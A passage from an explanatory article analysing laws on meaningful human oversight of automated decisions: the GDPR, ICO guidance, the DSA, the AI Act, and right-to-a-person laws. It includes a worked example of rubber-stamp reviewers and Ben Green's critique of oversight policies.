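A company that properly reviews 200 of 1,000 such decisions therefore has to provide the safeguards for the other 800. It can't avoid this by asking a moderator to click "approve" on all 1,000, since rubber-stamping would not be meaningful involvement.

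The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator is also gathering evidence for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

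California sets a similar test in rules that require compliance from January 1, 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

### Complaints to platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove posts automatically if they tell the author they used automation, but it requires human involvement once a user complains. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a removal, a ban or a platform's refusal to act on a report. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The smallest platforms are exempt.

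A platform can probably have a language model draft a decision for a qualified employee to check. It is less clear whether a model may settle thousands of complaints under the supervision of one employee who does not check each one. The ban on solely automated decisions seems to rule this out, but the word "supervision" could be read as allowing it.

TikTok says that appeals "may be sent to moderators". It would fall short of Article 20(6) if the EU complaints it doesn't send to moderators got purely automated decisions. Meta would have the same problem if the reviews it has reportedly moved from humans to language models include EU complaints.

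EFF, a US digital-rights group, wants a clearer rule requiring human moderators to decide all appeals. This proposal goes further than the DSA's wording.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that build such a system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

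Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch. A company could teach its staff about automation bias and give them an override button, and they might still miss most of the errors.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws regulate.

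Most of the work in drive-thrus, call centres and moderation is not on the list, but some related uses are.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Taking restaurant orders | no |
| Answering enquiries or handling ordinary refunds | no |
| Removing posts that break a platform's rules | no |
| Detecting a caller's anger from their voice | yes, as emotion recognition |
| Detecting anger from the words of a chat | no, because the words are not biometric data |
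| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | yes |
| Assessing whether a customer can repay credit | yes |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' performance | yes |

Europe's high-risk rules would therefore cover a frustration detector that analysed a caller's tone of voice, but not Alibaba's, which worked on written chats. An assistant like Burger King's Patty, which tracks how friendly workers are, could count as employee monitoring. If it inferred employees' emotions from their voices, the Act would generally ban it.

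Article 50 of the Act requires companies to make sure customers know when an AI is taking their order, unless this is obvious, but the Act does not require a restaurant to keep an employee on the headset.

### The right to reach a person

Rules about serious decisions do little for customers with ordinary problems, but a few laws regulate their access to a person, whatever the problem.

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. These companies may not rely only on answering machines or similar automated means, and customers can ask for a person. The law also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. It took effect in December 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt.

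EU law gives similar rights in particular sectors. Article 12 of the DSA requires online services to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance and has applied since June 19, 2026. If a provider uses a chatbot or similar online tool, customers can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

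In July 2025, US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The bill would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI, and would let customers ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

These laws require a company to transfer customers to a person when they ask for one. A company covered by the Spanish law can still have an AI answer first, but it would be taking a legal risk if it configured the AI to keep refusing those requests. Access to a person doesn't by itself amount to meaningful involvement. A human agent who answers within three minutes but has no authority to reopen a closed account would not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

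### Twenty seconds and a 99% approval rate

Suppose a marketplace's AI recommends closing sellers' accounts for fraud. A trained reviewer has full authority to overrule the AI, but has 20 seconds for each case and approves 99% of its recommendations.

The reviewer acts before the closure and can prevent it, which meets most of the ICO's criteria. However, the reviewer may not meet the criterion of taking the relevant data into account. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. That could be enough for a short post, and the Snapchat moderators described earlier averaged about 18 seconds, but it is not enough for a seller's order history, several complaints and the seller's reply.

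Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that human intervention becomes less meaningful when people have less time for it, but that no single length of time is ideal. It cites research that concluded it would be hard to call moderators who had only a few seconds per post actual decision-makers.

The approval rate is harder to interpret. The Dutch draft treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. In a seven-hour day, the reviewer handles 1,260 cases and overturns about 13. If an independent audit finds that 3% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer corrected at most about a third of the roughly 38 mistakes. If only 1% are wrong, the reviewer could have corrected all of them.

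On these facts, the account closures are probably solely automated under both the EU and UK tests, mainly because each review lasts only 20 seconds. The marketplace might show otherwise if each file were very short or the screen reliably presented the decisive evidence. The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, so the marketplace could not rely on the reviewer's job description alone.

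The answer could change if the same reviewer decided complaints about short posts. The reviewer would probably satisfy Article 20(6) of the DSA if they were suitably qualified and had time to read the post and the complaint. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to either job.

Testing reviewers with planted errors would provide better evidence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests this and calls it "mystery-shopping". If a reviewer catches all 14 of 14 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that the reviewer would catch at least 80% of similar errors.

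### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, a US researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues that such rules can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and makes two connected criticisms.

Policies that require people to oversee algorithms have two problems. First, people can't do what the policies expect of them. They often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, so their review does not reliably protect the public. Second, the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who has the final say, and that person may get the blame if something goes wrong. Without the reviewer, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or abandon it.

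From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a handbook also warned advisers that the system recorded every change, and they rarely overrode the algorithm.

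Green's first criticism is strongest for predictions, such as whether someone will remain unemployed, because a reviewer can't look up the answer. Many service decisions are easier to check. An agent can find out whether a customer paid twice, and a moderator can see whether a post contains a slur. The evidence from experienced moderators also suggests that people can review some material competently, so "oversight fails" is too broad a claim for this kind of work.

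The second criticism applies to service work too. A platform accused of wrongly banning people could cite its human reviewers in its defense, even if each had only 20 seconds per case. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

One reply accepts much of the criticism and proposes that the law require organisations to prove by testing that their oversight works. A reviewer's presence alone would then no longer make a system acceptable. Green similarly proposes that agencies justify their use of an algorithm and provide evidence for any human oversight they rely on, with public review before adoption.

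Existing rules mostly concern conditions such as reviewers' authority and training. A test using planted cases would measure results rather than these conditions. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If reviewers did not improve on the machine's decisions in the planted cases, the company could not count them as a safeguard.

A company that designs its own test may choose errors that are easy to catch, and some failures are hard to turn into test cases. EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A test that contained only factual mistakes would not reveal these tendencies.

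Testing reviewers also doesn't fix a system whose rules are wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatches in income data, and staff processed many of them without proper review because managers put volume ahead of accuracy. But the scheme's method of averaging annual income was also unlawful, so a careful reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have approved debts that people did not owe. Testing reviewers is therefore a good reply to Green only if an outsider chooses some of the test cases and the organisation first shows that the system is lawful and accurate enough to use.
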